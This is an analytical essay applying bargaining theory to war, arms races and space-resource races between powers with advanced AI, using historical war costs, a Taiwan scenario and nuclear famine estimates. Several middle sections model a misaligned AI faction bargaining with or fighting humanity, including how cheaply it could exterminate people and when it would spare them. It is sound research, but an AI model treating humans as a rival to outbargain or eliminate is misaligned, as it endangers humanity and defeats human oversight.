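# What war, arms and resource races would cost if powers with advanced AI fail to reach a bargain

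## What counts as a breakdown and what it is compared with

When two parties want the same thing and no court or police force has authority over them, they can agree on how to divide it or struggle over it. Economists and political scientists have long studied that choice, mostly with states, land and armies in mind. Advanced AI, meaning systems able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, could bring new parties into such disputes and greatly increase what there is to divide. A breakdown occurs when the parties fail to agree on a division and a war, an armed peace or an open race follows. To estimate the losses from a breakdown, an analyst has to know who the parties are, what they could have divided, which losses to count and what would have happened otherwise.

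### The powers and the prize

A power is any state, company, coalition or AI system that controls advanced AI and can bargain or fight for itself. The usual examples are the United States and China. They are also the main examples in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. The essay notes that the same reasoning could apply to companies, other states, coalitions and individuals.

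It is less obvious whether an AI system could itself be a party. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI systems could be parties if their goals conflicted with people's, they could anticipate other agents' decisions and they had roughly human-level power. They would not need a government, so a party could be a single very capable system, a swarm of identical copies or a corporation of different systems. The condition about power matters because bargaining models apply poorly when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. That side loses almost nothing by fighting, as when a person treads on an anthill, and so has almost nothing to gain by negotiating.

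The powers could divide economic output over the coming decades, safety from attack, and the resources of the solar system, above all sunlight. Security is hard to divide because a missile that makes one side feel safer makes the other feel less safe, but two powers can still agree on limits that leave both safer than a build-up would. Forethought's essay describes possible permits to capture a fraction of the Sun's energy, and tradeable titles to stars.

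*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that if the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, nothing leaving Earth today, not even a signal, could ever get more than 16.5 billion light years away. The roughly 20 billion galaxies within that distance make up the reachable universe. A fleet that averaged half the speed of light could cover half the radius, and therefore an eighth of the volume.

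The prize is everything the powers could divide if they agreed. Its value is set to 1, so every loss is a fraction of the prize, however large the prize is. An expected winner is a power that puts its own chance of winning above one half. For example, power A is an expected winner if it expects to beat power B with probability 0.8.

### War, armed peace and open race

War is the familiar form of breakdown. Goldstein defines it broadly, as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal, and lists its costs as deaths, wrecked infrastructure, and military use of resources that could have gone into civilian goods.

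In an armed peace, the two sides don't fight, but each keeps its share only by continuing to pay for the arms to defend it. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), the political scientist James Fearon models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arming deters the rival, but it also makes peace worth less to the state that pays for it. That state then has less to lose by attacking, so its rival needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival too. A war that settled the matter permanently would let the winner stop this spending, so an armed peace that is expensive enough can make war look better by comparison.

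An open race is a rush to take what nobody yet owns, or to build the AI system that would allow its owner to take it. Racers waste resources trying to arrive first, and they leave safety work undone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains how a race can also turn into a war before anyone has finished. It says that a country which alone built artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could constrain it. That country would then keep its earlier treaties only for as long as it chose. Rivals who see this coming have a reason to strike while they still can.

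A race for space might instead end in an armed peace, with the claimants guarding what they had grabbed. When one kind of breakdown can lead to another, their costs overlap. The expected cost of a race already includes the chance that it ends in war, so an estimate that adds the same war separately counts it twice.

### Which losses count

Suppose B owns a factory worth 0.10 of the prize. If A seizes it intact, B loses 0.10 and A gains 0.10, which is a transfer. If A bombs the factory, B still loses 0.10 but A gains nothing. Economists call this a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody's gain.

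Real campaigns both transfer value and destroy it. Suppose A captures a factory worth 0.10 of the whole prize from B, but the fighting destroys 0.03 and A spends 0.02 on shells. A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.10, so the deadweight loss is 0.05. The destroyed share, *d*, is the fraction of the whole prize that a breakdown destroys in this way. It excludes transfers, however much they hurt the loser, because a bargain can only save what would otherwise have gone to neither side.

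Some deadweight losses can be repaired. If a factory is bombed, its owners lose the cost of rebuilding it and the output they miss in the meantime. Human extinction is a permanent loss because nobody would be left to repair it.

How much a loss matters also depends on what the loser wanted the resources for. People with linear values regard twice the resources as twice as good, however much they already have. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of someone who thinks 2,000 blissful copies of themselves would be exactly twice as good as 1,000. People with satiable values can be almost fully satisfied by a limited amount. The essay also describes a group that wants a good society by common-sense standards and could build it in the Milky Way, while another group, which wants as much total wellbeing as possible, takes all the other galaxies. Each gets nearly everything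 it wanted. If a disaster later ruined half of those other galaxies, the second group would lose half of what it cared about, while the first would lose almost nothing.

Many powers probably fall somewhere in between. In a case from Forethought's 2026 essay, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1, while a deal would guarantee each 5,000. If both value resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the deal guarantees.

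For a power with linear values, however, the gamble has an average value of 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal offers. The example leaves out destruction, and without it such a power has no reason to settle, so its case for a bargain depends entirely on the size of *d*.

Yet *d* depends on how one measures the loss. Suppose a war halves output for thirty years, after which the economy recovers in full. The survivors lose fifteen years' worth of production. If output would otherwise have held steady, and if one discounts later years at 5 per cent a year, as an investor might, the war destroys about 38 per cent of the value of all future output. On this measure the war is a catastrophe, with a *d* of 0.38.

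Now take the reachable universe as the prize and value it linearly. Expansion carries galaxies out of reach all the time, but slowly: by Ord's figures, each year's delay in setting out costs about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. A delay of a million years would forfeit about 0.02 per cent, and it takes a billion years to lose a fifth. If the war postpones departure by the full thirty years, the cost is some 90 galaxies out of 20 billion. On this measure *d* is around 0.000000005. (Neither figure counts the dead.)

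The second number is tiny only if the war does nothing but cause delay. If the war also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction, the expected loss rises to 0.001 of the reachable universe, as much as a delay of five million years. Ord makes the same comparison on a smaller scale, saying that going slowly for a year is worth it if that improves the chance of ever setting out by one part in 5 billion. For anyone who values the cosmos linearly, a slight risk of permanent loss can outweigh decades of ruin that later generations repair. Someone who cares mainly about the next few decades will rank the two quite differently without making any error in arithmetic.

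### Why fight at all?

If fighting destroys value, both sides could come out ahead by avoiding war and sharing what it would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the old question of why they fight anyway its standard modern form. He argued that a war can be wasteful even if the leaders on each side judge it a worthwhile gamble. Unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake, both would have done better to reach the same final settlement without a war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they did not find such a settlement beforehand. Many scholars had thought that the leaders' judgment was enough to explain most wars.

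He illustrates the point with two people who can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. A fight leaves them with $60 between them, so an agreement gives them $40 more to share, whatever the odds of victory.

A can still do better by bargaining than by fighting, even though it is the favourite to win. Its 0.8 chance of winning gives it a reason to demand a large share of the prize and gives B a reason to concede one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses the same odds for an imaginary Strongland and Weakville, which both gain if Weakville hands over 80 per cent of what Strongland could have expected to win. The bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to breakdown, widens as *d* increases.

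Fearon explains rational war mainly by private information that each side has an incentive to misrepresent, and by states' inability to commit to a bargain. He set aside irrational leaders, and also leaders who gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thought the second group very important in practice. That group complicates any estimate of *d*, because a war that destroys a third of everything may still look like a small loss to a ruler, or to a company's board, if almost none of the damage falls on the people who decide.

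### A deal that the powers could actually have

The cost of a breakdown should be measured against the best agreement that A and B could reach and keep. The most common error is to compare it with a perfect deal they could not get, one that costs nothing to police, never collapses and leaves the whole prize intact.

Forethought's 2026 essay favours early power-sharing between the United States and China but acknowledges how hard that would be. Sanctions and a damaged reputation do not deter a power that expects to dominate everyone else once it has defected. Proposed remedies include growing in step, so that neither side gets far enough ahead to cheat decisively; AI systems that punish violations automatically, even against the wishes of the government that installed them; and a jointly built force to police the terms. Nobody has tried the AI-based remedies, and the technology needed to cheat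 might be easy to hide.

Even a working agreement has running costs, as the older treaties show. The American and Soviet arms-control agreements relied on satellites and on-site inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that each side stayed open to the other's nuclear weapons. Such agreements keep some features of an armed peace. Whatever A and B would still spend on arms under an agreement should therefore be counted in the estimates for both the agreement and the breakdown. A short agreement doesn't avoid these costs. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, which probably made it easier to sign, but two powers that know their agreement is about to lapse may start racing for a stronger position in the next round of bargaining.

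Invented numbers show how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a breakdown between A and B would destroy 0.30 of the prize, while inspections and leftover arms under a deal would use up 0.05, and the deal has a one in five chance of collapsing into the same breakdown. The expected loss with the deal is then 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.11, so the deal saves 0.19. Comparing the breakdown with a perfect deal would overstate that saving as 0.30. If the chance of collapse were four in five, signing the deal would save A and B only 0.01.

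## How much loss makes an expected winner prefer a deal

Power A, which expects to win, will sign a deal only if its share is worth at least as much as the expected value of fighting. A deal can save much of the prize and still leave A worse off than fighting would if A's share is too small. The calculation therefore starts with what fighting is worth to A.

### The threshold

Suppose A wins with probability *p*, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the winner takes the rest. On average, fighting is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If *p* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.30, A can expect 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and B can expect 0.14. Both sides gain from any deal that gives A more than 0.56 and B more than 0.14, so A's share can be anywhere between 0.56 and 0.86.

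In general A's share can run from *p*(1 − *d*) up to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the distance between those limits is always exactly *d*. Goldstein uses the same test for wars between humans and AI systems. (His paper prints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is the least B would accept and not the most A could get.)

The width of the range depends only on *d*, so any destruction leaves some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, however strong A is. That deal may be harsh for B. If *p* is 0.8 and fighting would destroy only 0.01 of the prize, A won't take less than 0.792. A will accept a share *s* only if *d* is at least 1 − *s*/*p*. At the same *p*, a 70/30 split needs a *d* of at least 0.125, and an even split needs at least 0.375. The table gives the smallest destroyed share at which A would accept each of three splits.

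| A's chance of winning | A takes 70%, B 30% | A takes 60%, B 40% | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.90 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| 0.99 | 0.293 | 0.394 | 0.495 |

Even a power certain to win would accept half the prize if a fight would destroy the other half. The more a fight would destroy, the more the expected winner would concede to avoid it, but the size of the loss rarely affects whether a deal is possible.

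The formula doesn't predict which deal the two sides would choose. If they split the saving of 0.30 equally, A would get 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. A might find that insulting because it is less than its 0.8 chance of victory, but it is more than the 0.56 A could expect from fighting.

In Goldstein's version, the choice also depends on what a side already holds, because it prefers war to leaving things alone only if war is worth more than its present share. If A now holds 0.60 of the prize, it has no reason to attack for an expected 0.56. If it holds 0.50, it has a reason to attack, and B would have to concede at least another 0.06 to keep the peace.

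According to Fearon, the general result holds only if the prize is divisible and neither side prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. Suppose B values resources linearly, but A thinks twice the resources are four times as good. If A has a 0.8 chance of winning, no fixed split satisfies both unless *d* is at least about 0.09. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had preferences like A's, with Hitler as a possible exception.

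A lottery would remove the need for both conditions. If A and B drew lots for the whole prize at the odds of the war, A would have a 0.8 chance of winning all of it, whereas a war would give A the same chance of winning only what was left after the damage. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided damaging feuds by allocating construction contracts this way. The loser would still have to honour the draw. A seemingly good deal can fail because one side will soon be strong enough to break it, which is why Powell (2006) stresses large, rapid shifts in power as a cause of war. Resources spent guarding a deal also reduce the saving from avoiding war.

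### Costs that fall on one side

A single figure for *d* treats destruction as damage to the prize, which hurts whoever ends up owning it. Fearon instead gives each side its own cost of fighting. Both sides then prefer a deal to war if A's share is between *p* minus A's cost and *p* plus B's cost. Damage to the prize is a special case of this. If *d* is 0.30 and *p* is 0.8, A's cost is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and B's is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. The favourite bears most of the expected loss because it is more likely to end up owning the damaged prize.

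Other costs hit one side whoever wins. A's soldiers die, for example, or B's missiles flatten cities that A already owned and nobody disputed. Suppose a fight would destroy 0.10 of the prize and would also cost A the equivalent of 0.05 and B the equivalent of 0.10 in this way. Fighting is then worth 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 to A and 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 to B, so A's share can lie between 0.67 and 0.92. (Each loss belongs in only one of these entries. A city that forms part of the prize is already in *d*.)

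The smallest share A will accept falls only if A itself expects losses from war. B's expected losses increase the share B will concede, which adds possible deals that favour A. If a war would ruin B's homeland but leave A and the prize untouched, A would still demand its full 0.8. The prospect of a very destructive war can therefore give the expected winner little reason to be generous if almost all the destruction would fall on the other side.

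How much these losses matter also depends on the stakes. As Fearon points out, the same war losses matter more to states that have little to gain from winning. The loss of a dozen cities would be an enormous fraction of the value of a disputed province, but a far smaller fraction of the value of the solar system's resources.

### Easy wins and cheap wins

*p* and *d* often depend on the same facts, though this section has so far treated them as separate. A power that expects to win easily usually also expects to win quickly, before much is destroyed. The extreme case is Goldstein's anthill, which someone can tread on and lose almost nothing.

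Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is always one and a half times B's chance of winning. At *p* = 0.8, the destroyed share is 0.30 and A accepts 0.56, as before. At 0.9, the destroyed share falls to 0.15 and A wants at least 0.765. At 0.99, it falls to 0.015 and A wants 0.975. If *d* had stayed at 0.30, A would have accepted 0.693 at *p* = 0.99. An analyst who combines a 99 per cent chance of victory with the destruction expected in an evenly matched war will therefore greatly overestimate A's willingness to share.

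A high *p* can come with a high *d*, most obviously when the weaker side has nuclear weapons. A state with a few hundred warheads might have almost no chance of defeating a rival but still be able to destroy much of what the rival wants, so it can get good terms. In the invented example, if B could raise the destruction at *p* = 0.99 from 0.015 to 0.20, the least A would accept would fall from 0.975 to 0.792, even though B would be no more likely to win.

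### When both sides expect to win

The threshold also assumes that A and B agree about the odds. Suppose A still puts its chance at 0.8 but B puts its own at 0.4, so that the two estimates add up to 1.2. With a *d* of 0.10, A demands 0.72 and B demands 0.36, and there is not enough to go round. In general a deal exists only if the two demands fit inside the prize:

(*p*A + *p*B)(1 − *d*) ≤ 1, which means that *d* ≥ 1 − 1/(*p*A + *p*B).

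For A and B that comes to about 0.17. Disagreement can thus remove the bargaining range, which destruction alone never does. In Fearon's $100 example, if both people are sure of winning, both will hold out for $80.

Goldstein says a comment thread between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai, who both write about the future of AI, partly inspired his paper. In it, Wei Dai imagined an AI faction that expects to win a war with 99 per cent probability and humans who think they have a 50 per cent chance. These estimates add up to 1.49, so a deal is possible only if war would destroy at least about a third of the prize (*d* ≥ 0.33). If war would destroy only a fifth, the AI faction would want about 0.79 of the prize and the humans 0.40, which is more than there is to divide. With a third destroyed, they would want about 0.66 and 0.33, for a total of 0.99.

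Goldstein expects errors of this kind to be common. He thinks many people will assume that AI systems can never be anything but docile servants, and will in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. If an AI faction puts its own chance at 0.99, the *d* needed for a deal is just under one half. In a dispute between two parties, the required *d* can't exceed one half, because neither side's estimate can exceed 1. So if both sides accept that breakdown would destroy more than half the prize, no amount of confidence about who would win can rule out a deal.

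Both sides have to accept the deal, however, and the *d* in the formula is the destruction that each side expects. A side that exaggerates its chances of winning may well underestimate the damage too. Suppose A expects to win with probability 0.8 and expects the fighting to destroy only 0.05 of the prize, while B expects to win with probability 0.4 and expects the fighting to destroy 0.30. A then wants at least 0.76 of the prize and B wants at least 0.28, which adds up to more than 1, so no division satisfies both. If A had shared B's estimate of the damage, the two demands would have added up to 0.84, leaving room for a deal.

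Fearon draws on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. On that view, intelligent parties can keep disagreeing only while at least one keeps secrets from the other. Fearon discusses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and his notes quote a historian who found that many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, perhaps because it had deliberately hidden its strength. Japan's British allies had a more accurate view.

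Goldstein gives reasons to think that humans and AI systems would find agreement harder. There is no record of earlier wars between them. Scores on tests of AI ability can't be converted into odds of military victory, and some weapons that harm people, such as germs and poison gas, may not harm machines. Humans and AI systems may also analyse the same evidence differently, in which case sharing information would not be enough to bring them to agreement.

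An AI system could try to settle the matter by demonstrating what it can do, but this works only if the demonstration does little harm and doesn't teach the other side how to defend itself. For instance, a faction whose advantage comes from a flaw in its rival's computers that the rival doesn't know about loses that advantage by revealing the flaw.

### What a weak party can get

The largest share B can get in a deal is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), because A would fight rather than concede more. This equals (1 − *p*) + *pd*, which is the total A expects to lose by fighting. The first term is the chance that A loses, and the second is the destruction A would suffer if it won, multiplied by its chance of winning. At *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.30, B's maximum share is 0.44. If A is certain to win, B's maximum share is *d*.

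This limit is central to a dispute about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of people. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that taking power from humanity would serve a wide range of goals, so an AI with such goals would try to take it. Barnett objected in an online discussion of the paper in April 2024 that war usually costs more, and risks more, than trade between rational and well-informed parties who can negotiate. Standard economic models assume that strangers care nothing for one another, yet they don't predict that strangers will normally fight. In his view, the case for compromise therefore doesn't depend on AI systems sharing human values.

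Barnett doesn't think a settlement is guaranteed. He puts the chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction at roughly 5 per cent, if AI transforms the economy this century. Wei Dai's main worry about Barnett's argument was that humans couldn't know whether a much stronger AI faction would keep its side of a bargain.

A published reply to Barnett accepts that humans and the AI would probably negotiate, but argues that humans might get very little. They could demand no more compensation than the resources the AI would need to exterminate them. A pathogen, a poisoned water supply or a long interruption of farming could kill most people with far fewer resources than it takes to keep them alive. Humans could threaten to destroy resources, but even using every nuclear weapon on Earth might not do enough damage to an AI too widespread to switch off.

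People need quite a lot of land. If all 8 billion lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, their homes would take up about 4 per cent of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third. A settlement that left humanity with 0.01 per cent of the resources available today would be better than extinction for the few people it could support, but almost everyone else would starve.

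The objection is strongest if the prize is what exists on Earth now. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and humanity could live very comfortably on that. But people will need food in the years before anyone can collect that energy, which is also when an AI bent on rapid growth would most want the Earth's land and materials.

An AI that valued the whole reachable universe linearly might lose little by waiting. If leaving the Earth to humans delayed its departure by ten years, it would give up only about one part in 500 million of what it could reach, by Ord's figures. But this also means that humans gain little bargaining power by threatening to delay it. If their resistance could hold the AI up for only five years, it would lose half as much by fighting them as by sparing them. Delay gives an AI that is certain to win a reason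 to prefer a deal only if war would delay it longer than peace would.

Even a small chance of human victory would change this result. If humans had a 1 per cent chance of winning and keeping the prize, the AI would expect to lose 1 per cent of it by fighting, as much as it would lose by waiting roughly 50 million years. It should then be willing to leave humans the Earth and much more. The pessimistic version of the argument therefore depends mainly on very confident predictions that the AI would win. The difficulty of predicting such a war makes bargaining harder in other ways, but here it helps the weaker side.

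Thompson (2025) argues that the weak also have bargaining power because of the goods they could produce in future. In his model, a self-interested superintelligence stops short of taking everything in three situations. If several superintelligences compete, people can flee from a greedy one to a rival. If there is only one, it gains more by leaving people enough to keep producing, much as a secure dictator gains from a prosperous country. Even one with no long-term stake may prefer trade to theft, because people can withhold goods they have not yet produced.

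The output A would lose by attacking counts toward the threshold as one of A's costs. This helps humanity only while AI systems want something that people make. Wei Dai expected people to end up consuming far more than they produced, and pointed out that societies have often dispossessed or killed classes of people in that position.

Today AI systems are the weaker party. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) proposes giving capable AI systems legal freedoms, so that they could pursue their own aims openly and would have less reason to deceive people or escape. This would raise the value of peace to the AI rather than lower the value of fighting. It would help most early on, while an AI still had little chance of winning a fight and so could demand only a small share.

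### Settling to avoid the gamble

Everything above measures a party's welfare by its average share. Many parties also dislike risk itself, which can be enough to make them settle. Fearon notes that if both sides are risk-averse, a bargaining range exists even when fighting would destroy nothing.

Forethought extends its example of the United States and China to show how strong this motive could be at any odds. In the example, the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and each power values every tenfold increase equally. A power with a chance *p* of winning therefore finds the contest as good as a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units.

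The formula implies that A, with a 0.8 chance of winning, would accept about 1,585 units, or 16 per cent of the resources, in place of a gamble that yields about 8,000 on average. B would accept about 6 units, which leaves more than 8,400 to bargain over. A power with linear values and the same odds as A would accept as little as 16 per cent only if a fight would destroy about 80 per cent of the resources.

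Both sides prefer an even split to the contest as long as A's chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, the favourite wants more than half. A favourite with a 0.99 chance of winning wants at least 91 per cent of the resources. The surplus left after both sides get their minimum is then less than 9 per cent, compared with 98 per cent at even odds.

These figures depend heavily on how much the loser keeps, because a power that expects to be reasonably well off after a defeat has much less reason to insure against one. A loser left with a single unit has a ten-thousandth of what the winner has, and someone who values every tenfold gain equally would give up a great deal to avoid that. If the loser could keep 100 units, the least A would accept with a 0.8 chance of winning would rise from 1,585 to about 3,980, and A would refuse an even split once its chance passed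 0.85. If the loser could keep 1,000, A would refuse an even split once its chance passed 0.70.

It also isn't clear which powers would value each tenfold increase in resources equally. A government that mostly wants safety and prosperity for its citizens might come close, since it could satisfy most of its aims with a small part of the solar system. An AI system built to maximise some quantity might value resources linearly and be indifferent to the risk. If A is the AI and B is the government, B will accept a smaller share to avoid the gamble, and A can exploit B's fear to demand a larger one.

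Forethought also uses the model to argue for early deals. As a contest goes on, the odds tend to move away from their starting point, and a move towards certainty shrinks the surplus faster than a move towards even odds grows it. If A's chance of winning is 0.8 today and equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 next year, the surplus is about 8,410 units now and will average about 7,680 next year. The favourite has some reason to hold out, because its alternative to a deal improves on average, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now and both will still gain.

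That argument for haste does not apply to powers with linear values. If *d* stays the same, the bargaining range is as wide at odds of 0.9 as at 0.7, and the two sides lose nothing by waiting unless the favourite comes to lose less by fighting.

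## Estimating the losses from war

A breakdown does not always lead to war, and survivors eventually repair most of what most wars destroy. An estimate therefore needs separate figures for the chance of war, the damage that people could repair and the damage that they could not. If *w* is the chance that a breakdown becomes a war, *r* is the repairable damage as a share of the prize, and *x* is the chance that the war destroys the prize for good, the expected loss is about

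*w* × (*r* + *x*).

If *w* is 0.2, *r* is 0.05 and *x* is 0.01, for example, the expected loss is 0.012, or 1.2 per cent of the prize. (Nobody repairs anything after a permanent loss, so *r* strictly applies only to the other 1 − *x* of cases. This hardly matters while *x* is small.)

There is good evidence about *r* for conventional wars. Scientists disagree widely about nuclear wars, and any figure for *w* or *x* is partly guesswork.

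### What past wars cost

The fullest evidence comes from *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which covers 60 economies from 1870 to 2023. It identifies the countries in which each war was fought, measures the war's intensity by casualties relative to the local population, and compares output after the war with its prewar trend. Before this study, most knowledge of the subject came from the Second World War or from Britain and the United States, as Monteiro (2025) notes in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*.

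In a war of average intensity, the dead, wounded, missing and captured add up to about 2 per cent of the local population. Output in the country where the war is fought falls by nearly 10 per cent over four years. It is still about 5 per cent below trend after eight years, and a full recovery takes about twelve years. Since the average war lasts three years, most of the output is lost after the fighting stops.

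A country's losses from war depend heavily on where the war is fought. Even winning countries lose output if the war is on their own soil, while countries that fight only abroad show no fall on average. Bystanders can lose more than countries that fight only abroad. A country whose imports from the war zone were worth 3 per cent of its GDP loses about 2 per cent of its output.

A favourite that expects to fight far from home might underestimate its losses if it looks only at GDP, which includes spending on shells and soldiers' pay but doesn't subtract anything for deaths. Military spending rises by up to 2.5 per cent of GDP, about as much in countries fighting abroad as in those where the war takes place. People could have used that money for something else, so it belongs in the deadweight loss even when GDP holds steady.

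These results give a rough value for *r*. If output falls and recovers in straight lines between the points above, the country loses about 0.6 of a year's production in total. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, all future output is worth about twenty years' production, so the war destroys a little over 2 per cent of it. If that economy were the whole prize, a power with a 0.8 chance of winning would still demand at least 0.78 of it.

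In the study's main model, losses rise in proportion to casualties, so a war five times as bloody as the average would cut output by nearly half. Only about one case in twenty was that bloody, so this prediction rests on few examples. An earlier policy brief by Federle and colleagues put the average fall at 30 per cent after five years, about three times the loss the published study gives for the average war.

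### A war over Taiwan

Analysts can also estimate the losses from one particular future war. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the processors in phones and data centres. It estimated that the war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of global GDP, more than the world lost in either the Covid pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09.

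The estimate combines losses from a chip shortage, disrupted trade and a financial shock. Bloomberg Economics assumed that industries which need chips would shrink in line with the supply. Outside China, output would fall by 75 per cent in advanced electronics and by 65 per cent in other chip-using industries, such as carmaking. It also assumed that trade between the United States and China would fall to zero, that trade between China and America's allies would face 50 per cent tariffs, and that ports across East Asia would be disrupted. Where missing chips and lost exports hit the same industry, it counted only the larger loss to avoid double counting. It then added a financial shock similar in size to the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

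Taiwan would lose 40 per cent of its GDP, an assumption based on other modern wars. South Korea would lose 23 per cent, Japan 14.7 per cent, China 11 per cent and the United States 6.6 per cent. The American and Chinese economies produce roughly $30 trillion and $20 trillion a year, so together they would lose a little over $4 trillion. The rest of the world would bear more than half of the total losses. Those losses count towards the war's cost to the world, but they give the two main powers a reason to settle only if those powers care about the countries that suffer them.

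A 9.6 per cent loss lasting one year is only about half a per cent of the discounted value of all future output. If the world took as long to recover as a country does after an average war, the loss would be nearer 2 per cent.

The true cost could be higher or lower. Stockpiles of chips would reduce the loss, and the model includes a full year of disruption, although the fighting could plausibly last only a few months. But the model leaves out the loss of critical minerals from China and may understate a crash in AI shares. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, world GDP would fall by more than 15 per cent. Above all, Bloomberg Economics assumed that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, that neither country attacks the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. It acknowledged a significant risk that each of these assumptions would fail in a real war.

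### Famine after a nuclear war

In a large nuclear war, hunger could kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send up soot, and if enough of it reached the upper atmosphere, it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people, about a quarter of everyone alive, could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion, about three-fifths, after one between the United States and Russia.

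*Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, contrasts the estimates by Xia's team with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict that fires would produce much less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Soot in the lower atmosphere falls or washes out in days or weeks, whereas soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years.

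How high the soot rises depends on how large and hot the fires are, which depends in turn on what there is to burn in a modern city. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review Congress requested, found that nobody knows this well. Past city fires are a poor guide because building materials have changed. Rubble may also burn differently from standing buildings, and rain may remove much of the rising smoke.

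The review also criticised researchers' choice of wars to model. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the roughly 12,500 that now exist, and some assumed that countries would fire everything they had. The National Academies thought countries were more likely to fire about half. Their own scenarios use 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Using fewer warheads might not reduce the cooling proportionately, because once the smoke is thick enough, adding more may make little difference to how much sunlight gets through.

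The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. It stressed that uncertainty grows at each step from the explosion to the harvest, and that the gaps in knowledge are largest for the fires and for how people would respond. For instance, whether countries kept trading food could matter as much as how much they grew. The Academies want different teams to model the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do.

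Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in an aggressive nuclear posture helps to explain this difference, but accepts that neither side is politically neutral. Ross may be right about the scientists' motives, but they aren't evidence of how high soot rises. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

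The dispute over soot affects how much an expected winner should concede. Some of the scientists who predict severe cooling warn of "self-assured destruction". They argue that smoke from B's cities would ruin A's harvests even if A destroyed B's forces without being hit by a single warhead. A would suffer this harm whether it won or lost. If the famine did A harm equal to 0.30 of the prize, war would be worth only 0.50 to A, even with a 0.8 chance of winning an undamaged prize. If the sceptics are right and the harm would be only 0.03, A would reject any bargain that gave it less than 0.77.

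None of these estimates amounts to extinction. *Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly, and even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. After a nuclear war, *x* would mostly depend on whether the survivors could rebuild, which nobody has been able to study.

### What AI could change

The damage figures above come from wars fought with familiar weapons by people who had some time to think. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews reasons to expect that AI could speed up decisions until leaders no longer have time to signal to each other carefully, and that they may not understand how a machine reached its advice. It also cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more believable because they reduce human control. This could deter an attack,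 but with less human control a mistake would be harder to stop.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). A language model could still write the assessments and options those people read. Payne told Axios that nobody is handing a chatbot control of the missiles, but that such systems already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

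Payne expects AI to play a growing part in choosing targets, which could move *r* in either direction. More precise attacks on isolated bases would start fewer city fires. But if winning depends on chips and data centres, they become targets too, and many are near cities. Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to Taiwan's chip factories may be unavoidable even with precise weapons, because so many military targets are close to economic centres.

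New weapons are harder to include. The record of past wars doesn't show what an engineered pathogen or a large swarm of autonomous weapons would do. An analyst who relies only on that record implicitly assumes, without evidence, that AI adds nothing to *x*.

### The chance of war

The historical frequency of war is a starting point for *w*. Federle and colleagues found that a country has a war on its territory in about 6 per cent of years, but that figure includes civil wars and many small conflicts. Bloomberg Economics considers an invasion of Taiwan unlikely for now but thinks the risk is rising.

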